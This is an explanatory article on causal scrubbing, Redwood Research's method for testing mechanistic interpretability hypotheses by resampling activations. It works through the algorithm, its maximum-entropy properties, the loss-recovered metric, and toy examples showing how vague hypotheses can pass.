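# Degrees of freedom in causal scrubbing's resampling scheme

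## What kind of claim about a network does causal scrubbing test?

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces its outputs. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to describe a trained network's computation as steps a person can follow. Eight researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing*, a sequence of four posts they put online in 2022.

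In a typical explanation of a network, one part detects one thing, another part detects something else, a later part combines them, and the rest is irrelevant to the task. If a part detects only whether a sentence is a question, then swapping its internal values on one question for its values on another should not hurt the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network at once, choosing at random among those that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and measures how much of the performance remains. Because the explanation determines which swaps should be harmless, whoever writes it also partly decides how hard the test is.

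### Transformers, activations and ablation

These networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which usually has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several attention heads running in parallel, and each head moves information from one position in the text to another. The MLP works on each position separately.

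Each part reads the vector it receives, computes something from it, and adds the result back in rather than overwriting the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and at any depth it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the earlier components. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the architecture this way in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and showed that the heads within a layer are also separate terms in a sum. A researcher can therefore replace one head's term and leave the other terms alone. After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

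An activation is the value a component takes on a particular input, which is a single number for a neuron and a vector for a head. The loss measures how wrong the network's prediction was, and training adjusts the network until the average loss is low. Ablation means overwriting a component's activation with some other value and running the rest of the network as usual to see how the output changes. If the loss rises sharply, the component mattered.

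### The checks it was meant to replace

Researchers had been testing their explanations for years before 2022, but each team designed its own tests. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, studying a small network that had learned modular addition, believed that it relied on a few key frequencies. When they set those frequencies to zero, the loss rose sharply, while zeroing random other frequencies had no effect. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gave six lines of evidence that most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. It rated the overall case as fairly strong but not conclusive.

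The direct inspiration was another Redwood project. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, predicts the name that should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Their explanation involved 26 attention heads in seven groups. They ablated everything outside the proposed circuit and scored what remained for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, three criteria of their own. The criteria supported the explanation but exposed gaps in it.

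These practices are reasonable, but Redwood Research thought they would not scale to bigger models or bigger teams, because a reader had to understand both the explanation and the network deeply, and then use judgment, to tell how good the explanation was. The researchers wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a program automatically generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds on all of them. A good explanation should also cover both which components matter and what information each one handles. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, adds that ablations lend themselves to the first kind of claim much more than the second.

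Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight, later described the core contribution as a single number for a whole explanation, and thought this required applying every intervention at the same time. Shlegeris also thought few people had built on the work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, nevertheless lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check that a proposed mechanism causes a behaviour.

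### An average over a dataset

Causal scrubbing always tests an explanation of the average of some quantity over a dataset. The quantity is usually the loss. In that case, the dataset contains inputs with their correct labels, and the function under study takes an input and a label, runs the network on the input, and returns the loss. "The network gets low loss on this dataset" then means that this function's average over the dataset is low.

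Because the loss is part of the function, the method doesn't separate the network from the metric, and researchers can use other metrics. To study how a model continues repeated patterns, for instance, they can collect prompts that contain token A followed by token B and end on A again, then measure how well the model predicts B. The attention heads that continue these patterns also respond when the repeated tokens are merely similar, and Chan and colleagues point out that the dataset determines which of these behaviours the explanation has to cover.

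An explanation can therefore account for a network's mistakes as well as its successes. An explanation that the network uses a fallible rule of thumb, for example, predicts errors exactly where the rule fails. But an explanation has to account for the network's behaviour only on average, not for each output. The team chose this deliberately, because much of a network's behaviour may be noise, and a test that compared outputs one by one would require the researcher to explain all of it, even in a freshly initialised network that does nothing of interest.

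### The hypothesis: G, I and c

A computational graph is a diagram in which each node is a computation and each arrow, or edge, carries the result of one computation into another. Any neural network fits this form, whether the researcher draws a node for every neuron or lumps whole layers together. Causal scrubbing requires the explanation to take the same form, and so a formal hypothesis has three parts:

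- the model graph (G), which is the network, including its loss, written as a graph of computations;
- the interpretation graph (I), a simpler graph that, according to the hypothesis, the network implements;
- the correspondence (c), a map from each node of I to the node of G that carries its value.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a toy network. Each input consists of three numbers and a true-or-false label, for example (5, 6, 7, True). Nodes A, B and C feed into a node D, and the loss compares D with the label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D computes whether at least one check succeeded. In I, nodes A′ and B′ perform these two checks, and a node D′ combines their results with an "or". The correspondence sends A′ to A, B′ to B and D′ to D, and no node of I corresponds to C.

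The correspondence c must be an injective graph homomorphism, which means that it maps different nodes of I to different nodes of G and that every edge in I has a counterpart in G. For example, if A′ feeds D′ in the interpretation, then A must feed D in the network. Each graph also has one input node and one output node, which c matches up, so that both graphs can run on every item in the dataset.

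The rule does not apply in reverse, so G may contain nodes and edges that have no counterpart in I. In the toy network, for example, C feeds D, and the second and third numbers reach A, but I leaves these connections out. Such omissions are part of the hypothesis, because leaving a connection out of I amounts to claiming that whatever travels along it is irrelevant to the behaviour.

The triple's correspondence pairs A′ with A but doesn't specify which activations of A stand for "yes" and which for "no". The test checks whether inputs that A′ groups together are interchangeable as far as A is concerned, which is a weaker claim than a full decoding. The team thought this was enough for a meaningful test of most explanations in the field, but conceded that it would not rule out every wrong one.

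One more condition ties G to the real network. The two must be extensionally equal, which means that they give the same output on every input in the domain (the whole range of inputs from which the dataset is drawn), whatever happens inside. Two recipes show the idea:

- square *n*, then subtract 1;
- multiply *n* − 1 by *n* + 1.

Both give 15 for *n* = 4, and they agree for every other number too, though their steps differ. Since only the outputs have to match, a researcher may rewrite the network's graph into a more convenient shape before stating the hypothesis. The outputs must match on the whole domain, not just on the dataset. If the domain is all integers, "return *n*" and "return *n* without its minus sign" are not extensionally equal, even if every number in the dataset is positive.

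### Why the replacement comes from another input

To test the hypothesis that C does not matter, a researcher has to overwrite C's activation, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces it with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with C's average activation over the dataset. Resampling ablation replaces it with C's activation on another input, drawn at random from the dataset.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation from mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. The following comparison extends this split to resampling.

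| Ablation | Average level | Variation across inputs | Link to the current input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | removed | removed | removed |
| Mean | kept | removed | removed |
| Resampling | kept | kept | removed |

Which one is right depends on what "does not matter" means. If it meant that the network makes no use of the activation at all, the proper test would be to write in enormous numbers, or the computer's code for "not a number". Almost any real network would break, and nobody means anything so strong. Redwood Research proposes a better reading: the behaviour may well depend on what C's activations are generally like, but not on which input happened to produce them. Resampling tests just that. The replacement is an ordinary activation with all the ordinary properties, except that it has nothing to do with the input at hand. (For a component that does matter, causal scrubbing narrows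 the draw to inputs that agree on the relevant value.)

The team gives three reasons why zero and mean ablation do this job badly. The first is that they push the network into states that never occur in normal running. If a component's activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle. Zero is no more natural, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value from the model's standpoint. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. The head carries no information, yet setting it to zero could wreck the network, because later components depend on the 100. Engineers can build a network in which zero is meaningful, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) chose its normalisation step partly for this purpose, but zero isn't guaranteed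 to be meaningful in ordinary networks.

The second reason is that ablation can raise or lower measured performance arbitrarily. Imagine a network that predicts a quantity and gives larger answers whenever some irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation will make that component seem useful on data where the network tends to guess too high, and harmful on data where it tends to guess too low. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found similar evidence in a model trained on the GPT-2 small design. Oskin identified the components behind individual predictions, kept only those, and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a position works against the predicted token, so zeroing the rest of the network removes that opposition and makes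 the circuit look better than it is. When Oskin instead removed the identified components and kept the rest, the three methods agreed to within seven points. The choice of replacement matters most when a test replaces nearly everything, as a causal scrubbing run often does.

Finally, zero and mean ablation remove variation that the network may depend on. The team's example involves dropout, a training technique that switches off random components so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Suppose a network has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. A researcher then tests whether M2 matters by setting it to zero, which in this example is also its mean. This has the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over, the loss barely changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that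 M2 was doing nothing. Resampling instead replaces M2's output with its output on another input. M2 still appears to be working, so M3 does not take over, and performance falls.

The team admitted that the example was somewhat unrealistic. In real language models, other components often seem to compensate when a researcher ablates one, but they may not be backups that switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, scaled the signal in key components up and down by degrees in four language models judging whether statements were true. For 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined, the contribution to the verdict changed linearly. Most of these had been opposing the key component all along, and ablation only reduced that opposition. On this account, zero, mean and resampling ablation are different doses of one intervention, and the dose under resampling depends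 on which input supplies the replacement. If so, the toy example has the wrong mechanism, but it still shows that the replacement value can determine what a researcher finds.

Resampling has since become a common alternative to mean ablation, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) traces this to causal scrubbing. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the network needed, or it can "spoof" the network by inserting false information, so that later components respond to some other input or to a combination that never occurs. A resampled activation does both. To separate the effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that did the least damage and treated any damage beyond that as spoofing. On the sentence-completion task that Wang and colleagues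 had studied, the best constant did 17.7% as much damage as resampling for the median component and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so by this measure resampling is harsher than mean ablation.

For causal scrubbing, this objection concerns the size of a performance loss more than its existence. If a component carries no information relevant to the behaviour, a value from another input cannot introduce relevant false information, and the swap should not reduce performance on average. If the component does carry relevant information, the swap will expose the error in the hypothesis, but performance may fall much further than it would if the information were merely missing.

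## How does a hypothesis decide which inputs may be swapped?

A hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. If a node of G corresponds to a node of I, its activation may come from any other input on which the node of I has the same value. In the toy network, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so A′ has the value "yes" on both, and A's activation on one may replace its activation on the other. Inputs that share a value at a node of I form an equivalence class, so A′ has two classes, one for "yes" and one for "no". The second kind of swap applies to unimportant inputs, the connections in G that are missing from I, and its replacements may come from any item in the dataset.

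Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist". The hypothesis rules out some swaps and permits all the others. In every run, the algorithm makes as many of the permitted swaps as it can, including swaps within the proposed mechanism. Many circuit tests, including the faithfulness test of Wang and colleagues, ablate only what lies outside the proposed circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that causal scrubbing resamples inside the circuit as well as outside it.

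### The algorithm

The parents of a node are the nodes that feed directly into it. A parent in G is important if the hypothesis matches it with a parent of the corresponding node in I, and otherwise it is unimportant. A single run has six steps:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its label will score the run.
2. Start at the output node and look at its parents in G.
3. For each important parent, draw a new input at random from all those on which the matching node of I has the same value as on the current input.
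4. Move to that parent, make the new input the current one, and repeat until the path reaches the input node.
5. For all the unimportant parents of a node, draw one input at random from the whole dataset, run the network on it as usual, and copy their activations from that run.
6. Once every parent of a node has an activation, compute the node with the network's own function and pass the result on towards the output.

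In pseudocode:

```
one_run():
    x = random input from the dataset          # the reference input
    return scrub(output node of I, x)

scrub(n, x):                                   # n is a node of I
    if n is the input node: return x
    r = random input from the dataset
    for each parent p of c(n) in G:
        if p = c(q) for some parent q of n:    # important
            new = random input with q(new) = q(x)
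            value[p] = scrub(q, new)
        else:                                  # unimportant
            value[p] = activation of p on r
    return c(n) computed from value
```

Causal scrubbing draws samples starting at the output and working back to the input, then runs the network forward as usual with its weights unchanged. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such runs.

Agreement means that q(new) exactly equals q(x). The draw can return the current input itself. If no other item in the dataset has the same value at q, the draw always returns the current input, and the swap changes nothing.

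All the unimportant parents of a node share the random input *r*, so that the result does not depend on whether G represents an attention layer as one node or as many heads. This is a convention, and other versions of the algorithm differ. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formally restates the recursion with a separate random input for every unimportant connection.

### The toy network on 1,000 inputs

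Suppose the dataset consists of all 1,000 triples (x1, x2, x3) of digits from 0 to 9, each with its label. As before, under the hypothesis, A checks whether x1 exceeds 3, B checks whether x2 exceeds 3, and D checks whether at least one of those checks succeeded.

Six of the ten digits exceed 3, so the checks on x1 and x2 each pass on 600 triples. Both checks fail on 4 × 4 × 10 = 160 triples, so D′ is false on those and true on the other 840.

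Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). The table follows one possible run, treating each digit as a node of its own.

| Draw for | Must agree on | Eligible triples | Triple drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | nothing | 1,000 | (5, 6, 7) |
| D | at least one check succeeds, as on (5, 6, 7) | 840 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | x1 above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | 600 | (9, 2, 5) |
| B | x2 at most 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | 400 | (1, 3, 6) |
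| C | nothing | 1,000 | (2, 8, 6) |
| x1 into A | x1 = 9, as in (9, 2, 5) | 100 | (9, 0, 8) |
| x2 and x3 into A | nothing | 1,000 | (4, 7, 1) |
| x2 into B | x2 = 3, as in (1, 3, 6) | 100 | (6, 3, 3) |
| x1 and x3 into B | nothing | 1,000 | (7, 5, 0) |

In this run, A computes its activation from (9, 7, 1), B from (7, 3, 0) and C from (2, 8, 6). D combines the three activations, and the last node compares the result with the label of (5, 6, 7). The label is an important parent of that last node, so any new item drawn to supply it must have the same label as (5, 6, 7).

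No digit of (5, 6, 7) or (8, 0, 4) reaches the network through these draws. The reference contributes only its label and its value at D′, while (8, 0, 4) only determines the triples from which A and B may draw.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well on average after the swaps as before. A has received a first digit above 3, so its activation should mean "yes". B's should mean "no", and D should respond as it does to any triple that passes at least one check. But if A also uses x2, the 7 that A receives is unrelated to the 3 that B receives or to the 6 in the reference, and the network loses whatever it gained from A's use of x2.

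Fewer inputs are available when D′ is false on the reference. If the reference is (1, 2, 7), the triple for D must be one of the 160 that fail both checks. The triple for A must then come from the 400 with x1 at most 3, and the triple for B from the 400 with x2 at most 3. This is because the "or" is false only when both checks fail, but true for the other three combinations of results.

### Agreement with the last input drawn

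B must agree with (8, 0, 4), the last input drawn on its path, and no longer with the reference (5, 6, 7). B therefore has to use a triple that fails the check on x2, even though the reference passes it.

This follows from the hypothesis, because in I, D′ passes on only the result of the "or", so it should make no difference which of the checks succeeded. Drawing a new triple for D tests that claim. Of the 840 triples allowed for D, 360 pass both checks and 480 pass exactly one. If the run starts from (5, 6, 7), which passes both, the new triple therefore passes only one check in 57% of cases.

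In a network where D actually counts the successful checks and the last node relies on the difference between one and two, the description of D is wrong. If A and B had to agree with the original reference, every run from (5, 6, 7) would keep a count of two, and the test would never catch the error. If they have to agree with the last draw instead, the count changes to one in those 480 cases out of 840, and the loss can reveal the error.

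A and B also have to match the same triple. If each drew its own triple from D's class of 840, A would fail its check on 240 of the 840, or two times in seven, and so would B. Both would fail in about 8% of runs (4 in 49), although D′ is supposed to be true in all of them, so a correct hypothesis would lose performance. Chan and colleagues made this mistake in the pseudocode of their draft, which matched each new input on the node being computed instead of on its parent. Their prose gave the right rule, and the published pseudocode follows it.

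### One copy of the input for each path

In an ordinary network, a node has one activation at a time, and every downstream node receives the same one. But a hypothesis may permit different swaps along different paths from the same node. Causal scrubbing therefore rewrites the network as a tree, called the treeified model, in which each path from input to output has its own copy of the input.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show the construction on a network with two layers, f0 and f1. Each layer adds its output to what it received, as in a transformer's residual stream:

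A(x) = f0(x) + x

G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x)

(A is here the running total after the first layer, not the node of the toy network.) Writing the formula out in full gives four occurrences of *x*, one for each path, and treeification lets each of them take its own value:

G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

If all four copies of the input are the same, the treeified model gives exactly the same output as the original. To test the hypothesis that f1 does not use f0's output, a researcher replaces x3, the copy that reaches f1 through f0, and leaves the other three unchanged. Overwriting f0's output in the original network would not isolate this effect, because f0 also contributes directly to the model's output, and that contribution would change too.

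In the treeified model, replacing an activation means replacing every copy of the input upstream of it. A scrubbed run is therefore one pass of the treeified model on a mixture of inputs. Causal scrubbing can put a different input on every path, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use only two inputs in their own method, the reference input on all the important paths and one other input on all the rest.

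The drawback is that each layer of this kind doubles the number of paths, since every existing path can either go through the layer or skip it. Two layers give 4 paths and ten give 1,024. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with two parts that a path can go through or skip, so it has 2^24, or about 16.8 million, paths even if a researcher treats all the heads in a layer as one node and ignores the different positions in the text.

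The algorithm follows one path at a time instead of building this whole tree. It continues the recursion only through important parents, because an unimportant parent needs only an ordinary run on a random input. The compute required therefore depends on the number of paths in I. A hypothesis that groups most of the network into a few nodes takes little compute to test, but in the worst case the compute grows exponentially with the size of I, as a member of the Redwood Research team confirmed in reply to a reader. The team's most detailed hypothesis about a small parenthesis classifier combined up to 51 inputs in one run: four for each of two attention heads, 42 for a third head (one per position in the sequence) and one for everything else.

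*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for hypotheses that are even somewhat complicated, because it requires a partial run of the model for each of exponentially many paths. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, grew out of causal scrubbing and searches for a circuit by removing connections when doing so does little harm. Each test is quick, but a realistic model has many connections to try. ACDC also covers a much smaller class of hypotheses than causal scrubbing, which lets a researcher specify what information each node carries.

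### What the draws preserve

Redwood Research proved in Lemma 1 that every node of I receives the same joint distribution of inputs in scrubbed runs as in ordinary ones. A joint distribution records how often each combination of values occurs, so although a scrubbed run uses many inputs, no node of I receives a combination that never occurs in ordinary runs. In the toy network, D′ ordinarily receives "yes" from both checks on 36% of triples, "yes" from A′ alone on 24%, "yes" from B′ alone on 24%, and "no" from both on 16%. Over many scrubbed runs, the proportions are the same.

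The proof uses the fact that the triple drawn for D, taken by itself, is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 triples. The reference is also equally likely to be any of them, so it falls in D's "true" class with probability 840/1,000. The algorithm then picks each member of that class with probability 1/840. The product is 1/1,000, and the same calculation gives 1/1,000 for each member of the "false" class. This argument also applies at A and B and at every later important node, however deep the tree. The parents of a node must all agree with the one input drawn for that node, so the node of I receives exactly the combination of values that this input would normally produce.

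The lemma covers the values in I, not the activations in G. The activations of A and B come from different triples, so any pattern that linked them disappears unless I accounts for it. For instance, if both activations rose with x3, they would no longer rise together after resampling.

Many sampling schemes could satisfy Lemma 1. One gives every path the same input, which leaves the network intact and so tests nothing. Causal scrubbing uses the scheme with the highest entropy among all distributions over the copies of the input that satisfy the lemma at every node (Theorem 2). This means the draws are as random as they can be while each node of I still receives its normal mix of values. Chan and colleagues give this maximum-entropy condition as an equivalent definition of the whole method.

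To state the theorem, a researcher first rewrites the hypothesis so that I and G match node for node. Any unimportant part of G gets a counterpart in I whose value is constant across all inputs. All inputs then belong to a single class for that part, so any input may be swapped for any other.

The proof starts at the output of the tree and works towards the inputs, one node at a time. At each stage, imagine a cut across the tree that separates the output from all the copies of the input. Moving the cut past a node replaces the node's output, *v*, with the values that feed it, *u*. Let *w* stand for everything else that crosses the cut. Because *u* determines *v*, the following identity holds:

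H(u, w) = H(v, w) + H(u) − H(v) − MI(u; w | v)

Here H is entropy, and MI(u; w | v) is the information that *u* and *w* share once *v* is known. Lemma 1 fixes H(u) and H(v), and the previous stage has already made H(v, w) as large as possible. Only the last term can still vary, and it cannot be negative, so the total is largest when that term is zero.

In causal scrubbing, each draw depends on the rest of the run only through the value it has to match, so the conditional mutual information between the two, given that value, is zero. In the toy network, once A′ is "yes", the first digit that A reads is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, whatever digits B and C read. When the cut reaches the copies of the input, the theorem holds for them too. For a finite dataset, only one distribution reaches the maximum entropy, because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear.

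By the same argument, the maximum equals the entropy of I's output plus the information that each node of I discards. D′ receives about 1.94 bits from A′ and B′ and outputs about 0.63 bits, the result of the "or", so it discards about 1.31 bits of information about which checks succeeded. The random draws fill in what the nodes discard, and whoever writes the hypothesis decides how much they discard.

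### Class membership and encoding

The algorithm uses I only to sort inputs into classes. The researcher doesn't feed mixed values into I or compare its output with the network's. *Causal Abstraction* makes the same point about its formal version, in which researchers use the interpretation to select replacement inputs but don't intervene on it.

As a result, two interpretations that sort the inputs in the same way get the same score, whatever names they give the values. Suppose a second researcher proposes that A checks whether x1 is at most 3, that B checks whether x2 is at most 3, and that D computes whether at least one of these checks failed. This reverses every answer at A′ and B′, but the classes still contain 600 and 400 triples at A, the same at B, and 840 and 160 at D. The classes themselves are unchanged, so the same swaps are permitted. Giving both interpretations the same score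 is harmless here because they are equivalent.

The test also doesn't require the activations within a class to be equal. A might pass on the digit x1, with an activation of 4 on some triples and 9 on others. As long as the rest of the network treats all digits above 3 alike, swapping a 4 for a 9 doesn't change the output, and the hypothesis that A carries a yes-or-no answer passes. A researcher who then read A's activation as a yes-or-no signal would misdescribe the encoding, while correctly describing how the network uses it on this dataset.

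### From scrubbed loss to loss recovered

The scrubbed loss is hard to interpret by itself, because a loss of 0.2 may be excellent on one task and terrible on another. Redwood Research therefore reports where it lies between the intact network's loss and a baseline:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − baseline loss) / (intact loss − baseline loss) × 100%

The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss to the baseline, though it can fall outside that range. For the baseline, the team shuffled the labels so that the network's outputs were unrelated to the inputs they were scored on. Other baselines give other percentages.

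Suppose that the label in the toy network's task is true exactly when x1 or x2 exceeds 3, that the network classifies every triple correctly by the mechanism in the original hypothesis, and that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The intact loss is then 0. With shuffled labels, output and label are independent and each is true 84% of the time, so they disagree with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.2688, which is the baseline loss.

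Scrubbing with the original hypothesis leaves every answer correct, so the loss recovered is 100%. Under a false hypothesis in which only A matters to D, B draws its activation from a random triple. The answer stays correct when x1 exceeds 3, since it is "true" whatever B's value is. In the other 40% of cases the answer depends on B, and the random triple gives the wrong one with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The scrubbed loss is therefore 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192, and the loss recovered is (0.192 − 0.2688) / (0 − 0.2688), or about 29%.

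## Why can a vague hypothesis pass?

The original hypothesis about the toy network recovers 100% of the loss. A much weaker hypothesis, that the network computes whether x1 or x2 exceeds 3, also recovers 100%, even though it doesn't assign the two checks to A and B. Causal scrubbing lowers the score only when the swaps the hypothesis permits hurt performance, and a vague hypothesis permits few swaps.

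Redwood Research expected researchers to start from very broad claims, which easily fit a network's behaviour. The researcher can then make them more specific one step at a time while watching the score. When the team did this with its parenthesis classifier, the score fell because the more specific versions required more replacements, often several layers deep. A middling score on a specific hypothesis can therefore be more informative than a perfect score on a vague one, and a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the hypothesis was specific or vague.

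### Few nodes and few distinctions

A hypothesis can be coarse in two ways, which have opposite effects on how hard the test is to pass. The graph I is coarse if it has few nodes. A feature, the value that a node of I carries, is coarse if it draws few distinctions between inputs.

A coarse graph makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the researcher lumps A, B, C and D into one node of G and matches it with one node of I, which computes the "or" directly from the triple. The algorithm draws one triple from the right class and runs the whole lump on it as usual. A, B and C all receive the same digits, so any interaction between them stays intact. If the researcher gives A and B their own nodes, A may receive (9, 7, 1) while B receives (7, 3, 0), which disrupts any interaction between them that the hypothesis leaves out.

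Even with the same single node, a coarser feature makes the test harder because it allows more replacements. If the node supposedly carries the exact triple, no other triple can replace the current one. If it carries x1 and x2, ten triples qualify, one for each value of x3. If it carries only the result of the "or", either 840 or 160 qualify.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference in graphs with two interpretations of the same function, one with a single node and one with three. They call the three-node interpretation more specific because it needs three activations that are important in different ways. The claim that the toy network "only checks whether either digit is large" is coarse in both senses. Because it has a single node, the network's internals go untested, though its two large classes mean that the output is tested under many swaps.

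Other hypotheses combine a detailed graph with the finest possible features. ACDC, the search algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, considers only hypotheses of this kind. Each path through the network either matters or doesn't, and a path that matters may carry anything. All the swaps then fall outside the proposed circuit, so such a hypothesis can list hundreds of connections without any testable claim about what they carry.

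### The hypothesis that everything matters

In the limiting case, I has the same shape as G, and every node of I passes on the entire input. Nothing counts as unimportant, and every equivalence class contains a single triple. Each draw returns the triple already in use, so the scrubbed run is an ordinary run and the scrubbed loss equals the intact loss. This works for every network and behaviour, and a researcher can write the hypothesis down without looking at the network.

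Neel Nanda, commenting on the post in which Redwood Research introduced the method, described "everything matters" as the null hypothesis, the state of knowing nothing about a model. Chan and colleagues instead suggest that a researcher with no idea how a network works could propose that its outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. That hypothesis permits every swap and scores 0%, while "everything matters" scores 100%, even though both express ignorance. The scores differ because, of the two, only "nothing matters" is a definite claim that the test can refute.

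Shlegeris later thought of causal scrubbing as a way to compute a hypothesis's prediction, which researchers can then compare with the truth. On this view, the hypothesis that "everything matters" predicts that the network will perform exactly as well as it does, which is true but uninformative.

A hypothesis can also come close to this limit by accident. If a node of I takes finely graded numerical values, most draws will return the original input because no other input matches its value exactly. The researcher may believe that the node passed thousands of swaps when hardly any took place.

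### Measuring the difference in bits

The entropy identity from the proof of Theorem 2 can be used to measure how open a hypothesis is to refutation. The more random the draws, the more swaps the hypothesis permits.

To keep the arithmetic simple, take the one-node hypothesis and let each run use two triples. The reference supplies the label, and a second triple goes through the network. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely triples takes log2(1,000), or about 9.97 bits. If everything matters, the second triple must be the same as the first, so it adds nothing and the total stays at 9.97 bits. If only the "or" matters, the second triple is one of 840 with probability 0.84 and one of 160 with probability 0.16:

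9.97 + 0.84 × log2(840) + 0.16 × log2(160) = 19.30 bits

Put another way, "everything matters" allows 1,000 of the million possible pairs of triples, and "only the 'or' matters" allows 840² + 160², or 731,200. The table adds three claims of the same form. As before, the network answers every triple correctly. (Each figure is rounded separately.)

| What the node carries | Classes | Bits discarded | Total entropy | Loss recovered |
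|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole triple | 1,000 | 0 | 9.97 | 100% |
| x1 and x2 | 100 | 3.32 | 13.29 | 100% |
| Which checks succeed | 4 | 8.02 | 17.99 | 100% |
| Whether at least one succeeds | 2 | 9.33 | 19.30 | 100% |
| Nothing | 1 | 9.97 | 19.93 | 0% |

The first four claims have the same loss recovered, but entropy ranks them. However, entropy depends on the number of swaps allowed, regardless of how harmful they are. The step from the fourth row to the fifth adds only 0.63 bits, the smallest increase in the table, yet it eliminates the network's entire advantage over the baseline.

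Entropy also depends on the number of nodes. Suppose the researcher splits the single node into A′, B′ and D′ and, leaving C aside, lets A and B read one triple each. D′ discards 1.31 bits, and A′ and B′ discard 8.99 bits each, which brings the total to 29.26. That is almost ten bits more than the one-node version, although both interpretations compute the same "or". The totals are not quite comparable, because a run now involves three triples instead of two, which raises the highest possible total from 19.93 to 29.90 bits. Both hypotheses fall 0.63 bits short of their respective maximums.

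The choice between these two measures matters because the Redwood team tentatively suggested encouraging specific explanations with a budget for how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy. If the reduction is measured from fully random draws, the one-node version of "everything matters" uses 9.97 bits and "only the 'or' matters" uses 0.63, so the budget would penalise overly fine features. It would not favour the three-node graph over the one-node graph. If the two checks were correlated, the three-node graph would even use more of the budget, since the draws would have to preserve that correlation.

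### Twenty-four orders of addition

When a hypothesis makes specific claims about several nodes, causal scrubbing can be quite good at telling right explanations from wrong ones. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) tests it on small hand-built graphs whose correct explanation is known in advance. One graph adds four random digits in a fixed order, ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. The paper tests 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the graph might add the digits, and resamples 10,000 times.

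The true order had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping x0 and x1 in the first addition made no difference apart from sampling noise, as expected, since x0 + x1 equals x1 + x0. Other changes to the order raised the loss, and hypotheses with more incorrect additions had higher losses.

The input (4, 9, 6, 1), which sums to 20, shows where the errors come from. The graph's first node adds x0 and x1, 4 and 9, to get 13. A false hypothesis might have this node add x0 and x2, which sum to 10. The node may then take its activation from (2, 3, 8, 0), where x0 and x2 also sum to 10. But because the node really adds x0 and x1, it passes on 5 instead of 13, and with no other swaps the total becomes 12.

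All 24 orders produce the same total on every input. Causal scrubbing can still distinguish hypotheses that agree on input and output, as long as they put different values at the nodes in between. A researcher who wrote only "this graph adds up the digits", with one node for the whole calculation, could not distinguish the orders this way. The hypothesis would be true of a graph that used any of the 24 orders, and its loss would be 0 in every case.

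### One node for a comparison of reciprocals

A reader can easily mistake such a hypothesis for a stronger one, as in Scheurer and colleagues' second example. The graph receives two numbers from 1 to 9 and computes whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1. The hypothesis has a single node, "x0 is greater than x1". The scrubbed loss, this time the mean absolute error, was 0, the same as for the correct interpretation, while random labels gave 0.49.

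The two descriptions sort the 81 possible pairs identically. In 36 of them x0 is greater, so its reciprocal is smaller, and in the other 45 neither is true. Every permitted swap exchanges two pairs with the same answer, so the output never changes. Since each individual output is right, averaging does not explain why the hypothesis passes. Some false hypotheses get individual outputs wrong and still pass, but that is a separate problem.

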